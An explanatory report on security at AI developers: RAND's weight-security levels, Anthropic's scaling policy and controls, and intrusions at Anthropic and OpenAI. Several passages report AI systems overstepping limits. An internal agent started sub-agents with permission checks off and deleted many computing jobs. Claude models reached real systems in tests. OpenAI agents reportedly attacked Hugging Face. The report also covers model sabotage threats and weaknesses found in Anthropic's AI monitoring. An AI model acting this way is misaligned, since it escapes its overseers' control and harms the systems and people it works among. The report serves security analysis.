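# Security at AI developers: in-house capacity and shared standards

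## What AI developers must protect, and what counts as adequate

Security at AI developers means preventing outsiders, dishonest employees and, increasingly, the developers' own AI systems from stealing, altering or misusing what these companies hold. A few frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current capability, employ large security staffs, while many smaller developers train, adapt or serve models with few or no security specialists. This difference matters to people other than the companies' owners, because a dangerous model can do the same harm whichever company lost it.

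The main candidates for protecting the whole sector are company security teams, rules the industry sets for itself, and common standards from outside. Comparing them requires specifying what to protect and from which attackers, because "secure" means little without both.

### What there is to steal or misuse

Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves, have drawn the most attention. Whoever copies them can run the model without having to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that training a leading model takes thousands of processor-years, huge collections of data and considerable expertise. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids all this, but still needs the model's architecture (its structure before training, which the weights may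 partly reveal) and computers to run it on, at an estimated cost in 2024 of less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief can also remove the model's safety training, as Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights.

The size of frontier models helps defenders in two ways. The weights fill terabytes, so copying them out is easier to notice than stealing a document. The largest models also need a lot of hardware to run. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, recommends 64 or more specialised chips for its openly published Kimi K3, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an article on national dependence on foreign AI. The hardware requirement would hamper a lone thief more than a state or a well-funded criminal group.

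Algorithmic insights are the know-how behind a model, held in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers, the technique that made chatbots usable. A spy who learned of it before publication would have had no model to run, but with chips, data and engineers, he could have improved every model he trained afterwards. Some of the most valuable insights are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call, which limits on network traffic cannot catch.

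Customer data includes what people type into a model, the files they upload, and their account and payment details. Protecting it is much the same problem for an AI developer as for any other software company.

Access to a restricted model can be worth stealing even without the weights. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic probes unauthorised access to Mythos AI model* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview to 40 major technology firms so that they could repair their software before hackers had anything comparable. A small group from a private online forum gained access anyway. According to Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, one member was a contractor for Anthropic, and the group guessed the model's online location from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade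 of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that Mercor's attackers had got in through an open-source tool. The group apparently only tried the model out. Anthropic said it had no evidence of access beyond a vendor's environment, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*. None of these accounts mentions the weights being copied, but the group was able to use a model that Anthropic had tried to restrict.

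Developers also have to protect the machines on which their own agents run. An agent is a model that acts with some independence, writing and running code, opening files and calling other services. Thiergart argues that developers should treat agents as a new type of insider, the usual term for someone with legitimate access who misuses it or whose access others exploit. The failure can be mundane, as when a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase shows an employee material that the employee has no permission to see. It can also be serious, as when an AI system attacks the infrastructure that hosts it. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society where effort would do the most good for its cost, and the study of such attacks came fifth.

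### A scale built on attackers

Security for model weights is usually measured on the five-level scale that RAND, an American research organisation, published in 2024 after interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. Five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, describe the people, time and money an attacker puts into a single operation, and each Security Level (SL) has the same number as the class it should stop. The levels are cumulative. The last column of the table below lists only a few of the measures in each benchmark.

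| Attacker class | Roughly equivalent to | Level | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | Multifactor login, standard commercial security products |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | Weights on servers only, outside reviews, qualified staff always available |
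| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | SL3 | Restricted software interface to the weights, insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
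| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades | SL5 | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

An attacker's budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold again to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. RAND puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures differ. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. RAND says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but that one could only "plausibly" claim this of an SL5 system. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was currently out of reach and that companies would probably need help from the national security community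 to achieve it.

RAND counted 38 attack vectors for reaching a model's weights, in nine categories. They include compromising credentials, attacking through suppliers and recruiting people inside the company. A company that spends heavily on network security can still lose its weights if an attacker bribes an engineer, because strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another.

The scale is most reliable at its lower end, where the experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require. They disagreed widely about the higher levels, which matter most for the most dangerous models. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The attacker classes may also be going out of date. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay from the American think tank IFP, warns that AI models will increasingly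 empower attackers with few resources. If one professional with a good model can now do what took ten people in 2024, a company that prepared for OC2 faces something closer to OC3.

### Adequate for what, and against whom

Here, security is adequate when it can likely stop a given attacker from getting a given asset. The term is useful only when both are specified. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended the five security levels from weights to insights, let the company choose the level. They accept that a developer might hold its weights to level 4 and its insights to level 2.

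A hypothetical company of sixty people has trained a model close to the frontier. It requires multifactor login, encrypts its disks, installs updates quickly, keeps the weights on guarded servers, hires outside testers and has a qualified person on call at all hours. An opportunistic hacker who wants customer records will probably fail and move on to an easier target, so the company's security is adequate for protecting customer data against that attacker. But a foreign intelligence service or an engineer about to leave for a rival may want the weights, and the company's security is inadequate for protecting them because nobody designed these defences to stop either of those attackers.

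The company may have no strong reason to close that gap. Customers whose records leak can sue or leave, but if someone uses a stolen model to harm people who were never customers, the company doesn't bear most of the loss. RAND similarly argues that letting each organisation define its own security needs, as general cybersecurity frameworks do, is reasonable when organisations answer mainly for their own economic well-being but a problem when their security has broad consequences for society.

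Companies' public claims need to be read the same way. For instance, in its 2026 documents Anthropic claims protection against non-state actors and unsophisticated insiders but excludes nation-state attackers, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). Some developers commit to securing weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In May 2025, Thiergart personally estimated that most frontier laboratories were somewhere between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with some much lower. The estimate is well over a year old, and no outside audit supported it.

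### Three kinds of smaller firm

Smaller developers have quite different problems from one another. Those in the worst position are small laboratories that train models near the frontier and keep the weights private, because their weights are as worth stealing as a large developer's and attract the same attackers. The SL2 benchmark already calls for qualified security people at all times, so a laboratory with no security staff, in-house or hired from outside, misses it however careful its engineers are. SL3 adds a team with experience of persistent, well-resourced attackers, and an elite outside group to test the defences.

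A publisher of open weights puts its models online for anyone to download, so theft of those weights is not a concern. RAND leaves published models out of its scale because securing particular copies of them achieves nothing. The danger is tampering, since an attacker who steals the credentials of the publisher's distribution account could replace the model, or the software that comes with it, with a doctored version that users would install in good faith. Theft also remains a concern until the day of publication. RAND cites one known case, and arguably a second, of a leading model that leaked irreversibly. Its references are to Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024, both companies known for open weights.

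Companies that build on others' models, usually through a paid connection to the developer's servers, hold no frontier weights, but they do hold customer data and the keys to their provider's service. Some also run agents with permission to act inside a customer's systems. The advice that accompanies SL1 is sensible for these companies: established products and cloud platforms provide a good deal of protection, and home-made security tools are more likely to introduce flaws than to fix them. But SL1 alone stops only the most trivial attackers, so these companies would need stronger security for any data that a professional criminal might want.

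One firm can be all of these at once if it is training a private model, has published an older one and has a product that runs on a competitor's model. A rule that sorts firms by headcount or revenue would treat all three the same way.

### Capacity, standards and checks

Security capacity is the staff, money, tools and authority that a firm has to prevent, detect and respond to attacks. At SL4, the benchmark includes a security team with the authority to refuse compromises that other parts of the company want, which money cannot provide. A shared standard is a written set of security requirements meant for many firms, voluntary or binding. An audit is an outside check of whether a firm meets the requirements, and certification is a formal statement that it does. Enforcement covers the consequences for a firm that fails to meet them, such as a fine, a lost contract or expulsion from an industry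 body.

A company can be well staffed for security but follow no published standard, or hold a security certificate but have nobody on duty during an attack. In a separate study of compliance regimes in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, RAND names four foundations: leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, verification of compliance, and enforcement.

Written security guidance for AI developers is further along than auditing. RAND describes its five levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", but other guidance exists. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) directs developers with unreleased weights to existing catalogues from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and there is now a first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The experts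 whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked developing auditing protocols for AI companies seventh among the most important priorities, which suggests that they considered the existing protocols inadequate. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such audits. They disclose this interest, and RAND had independent reviewers check the paper with it in mind, but it is still a reason not to rely heavily on the ranking.

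When AI developers handle security in-house, each company builds its own capacity and decides for itself what is enough. Its staff know systems that they could not safely describe to outsiders. But one team's idiosyncratic view can have consequences far beyond the company, and a company that can't afford a team has none.

Under self-regulation, firms set and enforce rules themselves, alone or through an industry body. Large developers can share what they have learned, and an industry body can act faster than a legislature. But it covers only the firms that choose to join, and its members must be willing to punish one another.

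Governments, standards organisations and powerful customers can set shared security standards. If someone checks and enforces them, these standards can reach firms that would never adopt them voluntarily. Compliance costs weigh most on small companies, and a rigid list of requirements can distract an organisation from the risks specific to it.

A sector can use all three, and Gekker and colleagues argue that no single company can handle nation-state threats alone. Anyone who recommends one of the three, or a mixture, still has to answer the same four questions: what it protects, against whom, who pays for it, and who checks it.

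## Anthropic: an in-house security programme and its stated limits

Anthropic has publicly stated which attackers it tries to stop and which it does not. This makes it a good first case study of in-house security because outsiders can compare its record with its claims, though most of the evidence comes from Anthropic itself.

The claims are part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks that the company introduced in September 2023. The policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 is separate from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. Part of ASL-3 covers what customers can get a model to do, while the ASL-3 Security Standard covers theft of the model's weights. The two scales differ most on insiders. SL3 is meant to stop an employee with access to the weights, but ASL-3 excludes the employees best placed to steal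 them.

### Attackers inside and outside the standard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025. Its ASL-3 security covers attacks by hacktivists, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It does not cover states that develop new attacks for a particular target, and the only threat from employees it covers is what Anthropic calls basic insider risk.

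Anthropic had just widened its exclusion for insider threats. Previously it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees whom a foreign government has recruited or coerced with great skill. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders acting for their own reasons. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision to a footnote. The company made the change just before releasing the Claude 4 models, and SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management, criticised it.

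Anthropic explains its reasoning in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). ASL-3 exists mainly because a model might help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic believes that the danger arises when many people can use a model without its safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting that reliably defeats the safeguards) is more likely to cause this than theft is. The company adds that relatively few employees might be able to steal a model, so they do not change the risk much. For models that automate AI research, it argued that the threat was sabotage by the models themselves, which generally did not depend on theft.

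The number of people who might steal a model's weights is a poor measure of the risk, even though Anthropic is probably right that most people who want to misuse a model would find a jailbreak easier. One employee who copied the weights could post them online, giving large numbers of people a model without safeguards, which is the outcome the company says it fears. Nobody could recall the published weights, whereas Anthropic can patch a jailbreak on its own servers.

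Anthropic gives some models less protection than this. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists controls against weight theft among the ASL-3 protections and identifies Claude Sonnet 4 as the most capable model kept under the less extensive ASL-2.

### What the programme consists of

In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding description of the controls it planned for ASL-3. The company would sort employees into clearance levels and give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights. Anyone who needed direct access would get it temporarily, after giving a reason, getting a colleague's approval and using a physical security key. Anthropic would use fake weights as bait for intruders, and technicians would sweep the offices for listening devices. The plans also included an insider-threat programme and outside testers, who would simulate attacks by employees and attacks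 through software suppliers.

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, lists ten controls on model weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is. Two people must approve access to the weights, so a dishonest engineer would have to recruit or deceive a colleague. Computers run only software that the company has approved. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, which limits how long an attacker can use a stolen session.

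Limits on outgoing bandwidth, another of the ten, rely on the weights being large. If a cluster could send out only 10 megabytes a second (an invented figure), a thief would need more than two days to copy two terabytes, and the people watching the network would have that long to notice.

The August report also contained caveats on six of the ten controls. Anthropic redacted them and did not say which six controls they covered. This was sensible, since a list of weak spots would help attackers, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether the two-person rule, for instance, has important exceptions.

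In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort that was the largest known commitment of staff and took priority over other work, including research where necessary. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Claude Mythos Preview was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and Anthropic was running its own agents on a scale that older access controls could not handle.

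Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. The company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

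For a few months Anthropic's security team seems to have had something close to the authority that SL4 requires. It is harder to know whether the team has as much in an ordinary month. Anthropic also concedes that the security effort neglected evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. In July the company disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during such tests.

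### Watching people, and watching agents

Anthropic told the Financial Times that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). It has hired from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring employees. In 2025 it also set up a national security advisory council, whose members include the former senator Roy Blunt and David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. Such people know how foreign intelligence services work, but an advisory council does not replace an audit.

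Before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic described the threat to investors in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Constantin quotes its statement that applicants using false identities have targeted the company and that it expects more of them. Anthropic also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. Employees under pressure from a foreign state are among the insiders that the company removed from the scope of ASL-3 in May 2025. The recruitment and monitoring suggest that Anthropic is working on this problem anyway, though it has not promised that it can solve it.

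Anthropic does not vet everyone with access to its models. Outside vendors vetted the roughly 50,000 people who used its human-feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and in April 2026 contractors at data-labelling vendors misused their access.

Anthropic uses Claude models to read the records of what other Claude models do inside the company. According to ai.rud.is, coverage in August was very uneven. One monitor read all the extended reasoning from common agent set-ups, while another read only 0.2% of miscellaneous internal traffic in which a model used tools. A staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

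In one incident, an employee whose AI use was outside both logging and automated monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletion, but an agent or employee who quietly copied something would not have left such an obvious sign. The company believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass.

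### From a commitment to a recommendation

Under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this approach. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. Version 3.4, of July 2026, contains the following security provisions.

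| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for a wider set of uses | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
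| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams | "Moonshot" security research, and logs of all critical AI development that AI systems search for threats | Security roughly in line with SL4, and controls on insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive |

Anthropic recommends a level of protection for the most capable models that it does not promise to reach. Its advice on insiders is also much stricter than its own 2025 standard, ASL-3. The two are not quite inconsistent, because the advice applies to far more capable systems than ASL-3 was written for. But a company that wants to control malicious employees by the time such systems exist would have to start well before then.

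Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a reasonable argument against pausing unilaterally but a weaker one against spending more on security, because a developer whose weights a state can steal may lose its lead to the people it was worried about. The harder trade-off is with speed, since isolated networks and restricted access would slow research.

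The policy still includes promises to delay development in some circumstances. One applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Another applies if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the catastrophic risks, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Anthropic would have to judge for itself whether these conditions hold, often with little information about its competitors.

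Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had launched its "moonshot" projects, which explore unconventional ways to resist the world's best-resourced attackers. The company publicly grades itself on goals like this one but does not treat them as hard commitments.

### What Anthropic concedes, and who checks it

In the August report, Anthropic again excluded sophisticated insiders and states with new attack chains from the scope of ASL-3. According to ai.rud.is, the company accepts that it lacks the level of security needed against those attackers, and says that no other frontier developer has it either.

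Anthropic's admission of its own shortfall is credible because it is embarrassing. Its statement about competitors deserves less weight, because Anthropic cannot inspect their systems and looks better if they all have the same shortfall.

The company also expects the task to get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies in maturity. With the help of models, attackers are becoming more sophisticated faster than defences are improving. Stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive as Anthropic closes other ways of getting at its models' abilities, for example by verifying customers more strictly. Some of the most valuable weights may belong to models that customers never see. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company had no plans to release a model it was using internally, which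 appeared more powerful than Mythos.

Outsiders have a limited role in checking this. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic requires a full external review only when a report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from the board, can request an outside review at other times. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the Trust had not done so for the August report.

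Anthropic has also promised a third-party review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers only procedure. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its reports on time without testing whether the bandwidth limits work. The best internal check may be that at least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report and can object if the public version is misleading. But these employees are not independent of the company, and in July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the group from all regular-clearance staff because some of the material was too sensitive to share that widely. The change probably improved security but weakened oversight.

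### The Cathedral intrusion

In early October 2026, Cathedral Systems, a security start-up only a few months old, told Anthropic that Cathedral researchers had entered its internal systems. The Washington Post made the case public later that month. Cathedral was working under a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for flaws, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*. Anthropic says Cathedral broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

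The companies differ on what the researchers accessed. Cathedral listed meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer data, and internal Slack messages, some about advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and basic account records for some customers and partners. Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) points out that Anthropic did not confirm Cathedral's list. Anthropic says the researchers did not access source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

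Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells security services and had recently won contracts with three federal agencies, while Anthropic was weeks from its stock-market listing. Alex Stamos, the security chief of Cognition, another AI start-up, offers a more useful opinion. After studying the findings, he called them serious and said Anthropic could have managed its outside software vendors better, according to Inc. Russia.

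The weaknesses Cathedral exploited were in other companies' business software, which it turned to after spending several days failing to break into Anthropic's own. The widely quoted figure of less than 12 hours covers only the later work by Cathedral's AI agents. According to the statement in TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day.

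None of this shows that ASL-3 failed, since the standard concerns weights and Anthropic says nobody reached them. An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration concluded that Chinese agencies would hardly have more trouble than a new start-up. That is plausible for office systems, but the intrusion is weak evidence of how hard it would be to take the weights. The intrusion is more worrying for algorithmic insights because, if Cathedral's account is right, a few days' work was enough to reach conversations in which employees discussed frontier models.

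### How far a rich company can get alone

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI stood at or just below SL3. According to the Reuters account in Daily Sabah, the claim rests on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify it. The rating fits Anthropic's own documents fairly well, which gives it more weight than an anonymous claim would normally have. A company that met ASL-3 exactly would still fall short of SL3 on protection against insiders, and Anthropic says it cannot stop the state operations that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

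Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, went slightly further, saying that the companies were "not even fully" at SL3 (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). She thinks that resisting a state such as China would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving employees less access, all of which could slow model development. She also argues that the companies need more help from the American government, including classified threat assessments and specialised expertise.

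Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency and was later a deputy national security adviser, said that the companies could do a lot more and should "be required to". Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments.

Rosen and Neuberger are each right about part of the gap. Anthropic could isolate more systems and cut employees' access further without anyone's permission. It has already reassigned 150 engineers and halted most new features when it thought the danger was great enough, so its failure to go further is at least partly a choice about speed and cost. But it cannot give itself access to classified intelligence, repair every vendor's software, or independently judge its own defences.

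The 60-person laboratory in the earlier example could not copy this programme, which involves reassigning 150 employees. Anthropic's spending also does not protect that laboratory's weights.

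## OpenAI: a large security staff tested by outsiders and insiders

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, can also afford a large security staff, and the newspaper report that placed Anthropic at or just below SL3 gave OpenAI the same rating. Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's security comes from the company's own reports, while most of what they know about OpenAI's comes from people who broke in, employees who complained, and prosecutors. These people see failures more often than successes, which may be part of the reason OpenAI's record looks worse than Anthropic's.

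### Who is in charge

Dane Stuckey has been OpenAI's chief information security officer since October 2024. In August 2025 the company hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as global head of corporate security. It has also recruited from the CIA, according to Financial Times reporting that Constantin summarises. Turnstiles and "tented spaces" close off parts of its offices, and private and public meeting rooms have different access rules. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, sits on the board.

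A small company could not hope to hire these people. It is less clear how much authority they have. According to employees cited in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), Stuckey and the company's president, Greg Brockman, make many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, is not closely involved. A president can overrule a product team that resists a security measure, but he also has to worry about the product's release date.

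### The 2023 intrusion

Stuckey and Mahairas both arrived after the first known intrusion, in 2023, when a hacker got into an internal forum where employees discussed the company's models. SweClockers reports in *Open AI hackat* that the forum was separate from other internal systems and that the hacker obtained no login details for them. According to a Reuters account that The Indian Express carried in November 2026, the hacker took details about GPT-4. OpenAI says he reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

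OpenAI executives told the staff and the board about the intrusion in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024) explains that they believed the hacker had not accessed customers' or partners' data and had no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the intrusion from the New York Times more than a year later.

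That reasoning gave little weight to algorithmic insights, which were what the forum contained. OpenAI's point about the channels is also less reassuring than it sounds, because although the hacker apparently missed the most restricted material, any employee, or an intruder posing as one, could read details about the company's leading model if Reuters's sources are right.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, had written a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" that year, about how easily China could infiltrate the company. He shared it with some board members after the intrusion. OpenAI fired him in 2024 over an alleged leak of internal information. He believes his warnings were the real reason, which OpenAI denies.

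At the time, OpenAI thought the loss posed no threat to national security. SweClockers reports that Daniela Amodei of Anthropic also thought the AI systems of the day probably could not do great harm. By October 2026, OpenAI was calling the protection of its technology "a matter of national importance", and it contacted the FBI when it found a recording device in its offices.

### Three researchers with a rival's model

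In late July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a security company, broke into OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude models. They were taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find and report flaws. According to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, they also hoped to earn access to an OpenAI model with fewer restrictions on hacking.

The researchers got in through another company's software, as in the Cathedral case at Anthropic, and reached the accounts of some users of ChatGPT and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Several of these users were OpenAI employees, whose accounts were connected to internal email and other company systems. The researchers could read people's conversations with ChatGPT. They also reached OpenAI's private code, where they submitted a harmless proposed change as proof. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach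 OpenAI using Claude tools*, they say they then stopped, without studying or downloading the code.

Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three, estimates that this would have taken him two to three months alone and without Claude. It took the team less than three days. An older Claude model failed at one step, but a newer one, released that night, succeeded the next day.

On RAND's scale, three days of work by three people is well within the means of an OC2 attacker, a capable person with several weeks to spend. The two to three months that Pedhapati estimated would have been beyond such an attacker. The estimate is his alone, and he works for a company that benefits when clients worry about AI-assisted hacking. The team also used a version of Claude with relaxed restrictions for approved security researchers, which a criminal would find harder to get. Still, IFP warned about this kind of shift.

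CBS News concluded that a hostile state could probably do the same, possibly faster. That seems right for employee accounts and code, but it does not follow for model weights. Nothing suggests the researchers tried to reach the weights, and OpenAI says it does not keep them in its main code store.

OpenAI reportedly fixed the problem within 14 hours of the report and paid Hacktron $6,500. In a shared Slack channel, Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths to demonstrate the company's vulnerabilities, but he later apologised.

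Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy non-profit, had a different problem in September. His team had found a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. He told Frenkel and colleagues that the report stalled in the bounty programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who all responded. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500. The company says it takes every report seriously, but a researcher without contacts there might have waited much longer.

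### The recorder in the conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI employees found an audio recorder plugged in behind a television in an executive conference room. The company concluded that someone had hidden it there about two days earlier. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept oral communications, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. He has pleaded not guilty, and the case has not been decided.

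Prosecutors allege that the engineer, a Saudi citizen who joined OpenAI in July 2025, used an internal AI tool to look up meeting rooms, calendars and executives' whereabouts. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that he was not authorised to enter the room. Prosecutors say cameras showed him there on 5 October, looking behind the television. The same day, security staff found a similar recorder in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building.

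The prosecutors have changed their account of his motive. In October they stressed his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that they said he might have wanted the recordings for his own business, a foreign government or both. In November they told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent.

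Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, then ordered the engineer's release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of the engineer's devices, dozens of them allegedly of meetings at OpenAI, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. The defence expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove unfounded. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

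For OpenAI's security, the access matters more than the motive. Whoever hid the recorder got it into a room where executives discussed research and product plans, despite the turnstiles and a former FBI agent running corporate security. Finding it within about two days was good work, and OpenAI says it has no indication that the engineer improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. But a recorder in such a room can capture algorithmic insights without any access to the company's network. If the prosecutors are right about the recordings, it captured some of the executives' conversations before it was found.

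An internal AI tool that can answer questions about rooms and calendars saves employees time, but it would also help anyone planning to record a meeting. If the allegation is true, OpenAI had a version of the problem that Thiergart described with coding assistants.

### What employees had warned about

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff began raising security concerns before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and took them to top executives and the board. Some staff came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security.

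One complaint was that anyone with access to OpenAI's monorepo, the single store that held most of its code, could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a service for storing code. The monorepo was so dense and complicated that an intruder might not have known where to look, which may have protected it, but AI agents can now do the searching.

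OpenAI replies that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain all its code or critical details of its models. One of Reuters's sources agrees that the company has restricted access to sensitive work. But the monorepo, which the employees were worried about, was among the systems that Hacktron's outside researchers reached.

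Three of the people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including its sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which researchers test new models. Employees often modified the tools for their own work, and these changes did not always get a security check. OpenAI says that it now conducts regular reviews, but it did not say when these began, and its answer does not rebut the complaint about earlier years.

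Pedhapati of Hacktron criticised OpenAI for relying on other companies' software, such as Slack, for critical work instead of building its own tools. But OpenAI's employees changed the sandboxes themselves, and those also caused worry. Building more software in-house would help only if someone examined it properly.

Frenkel and colleagues describe a more specific warning. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not adequately monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

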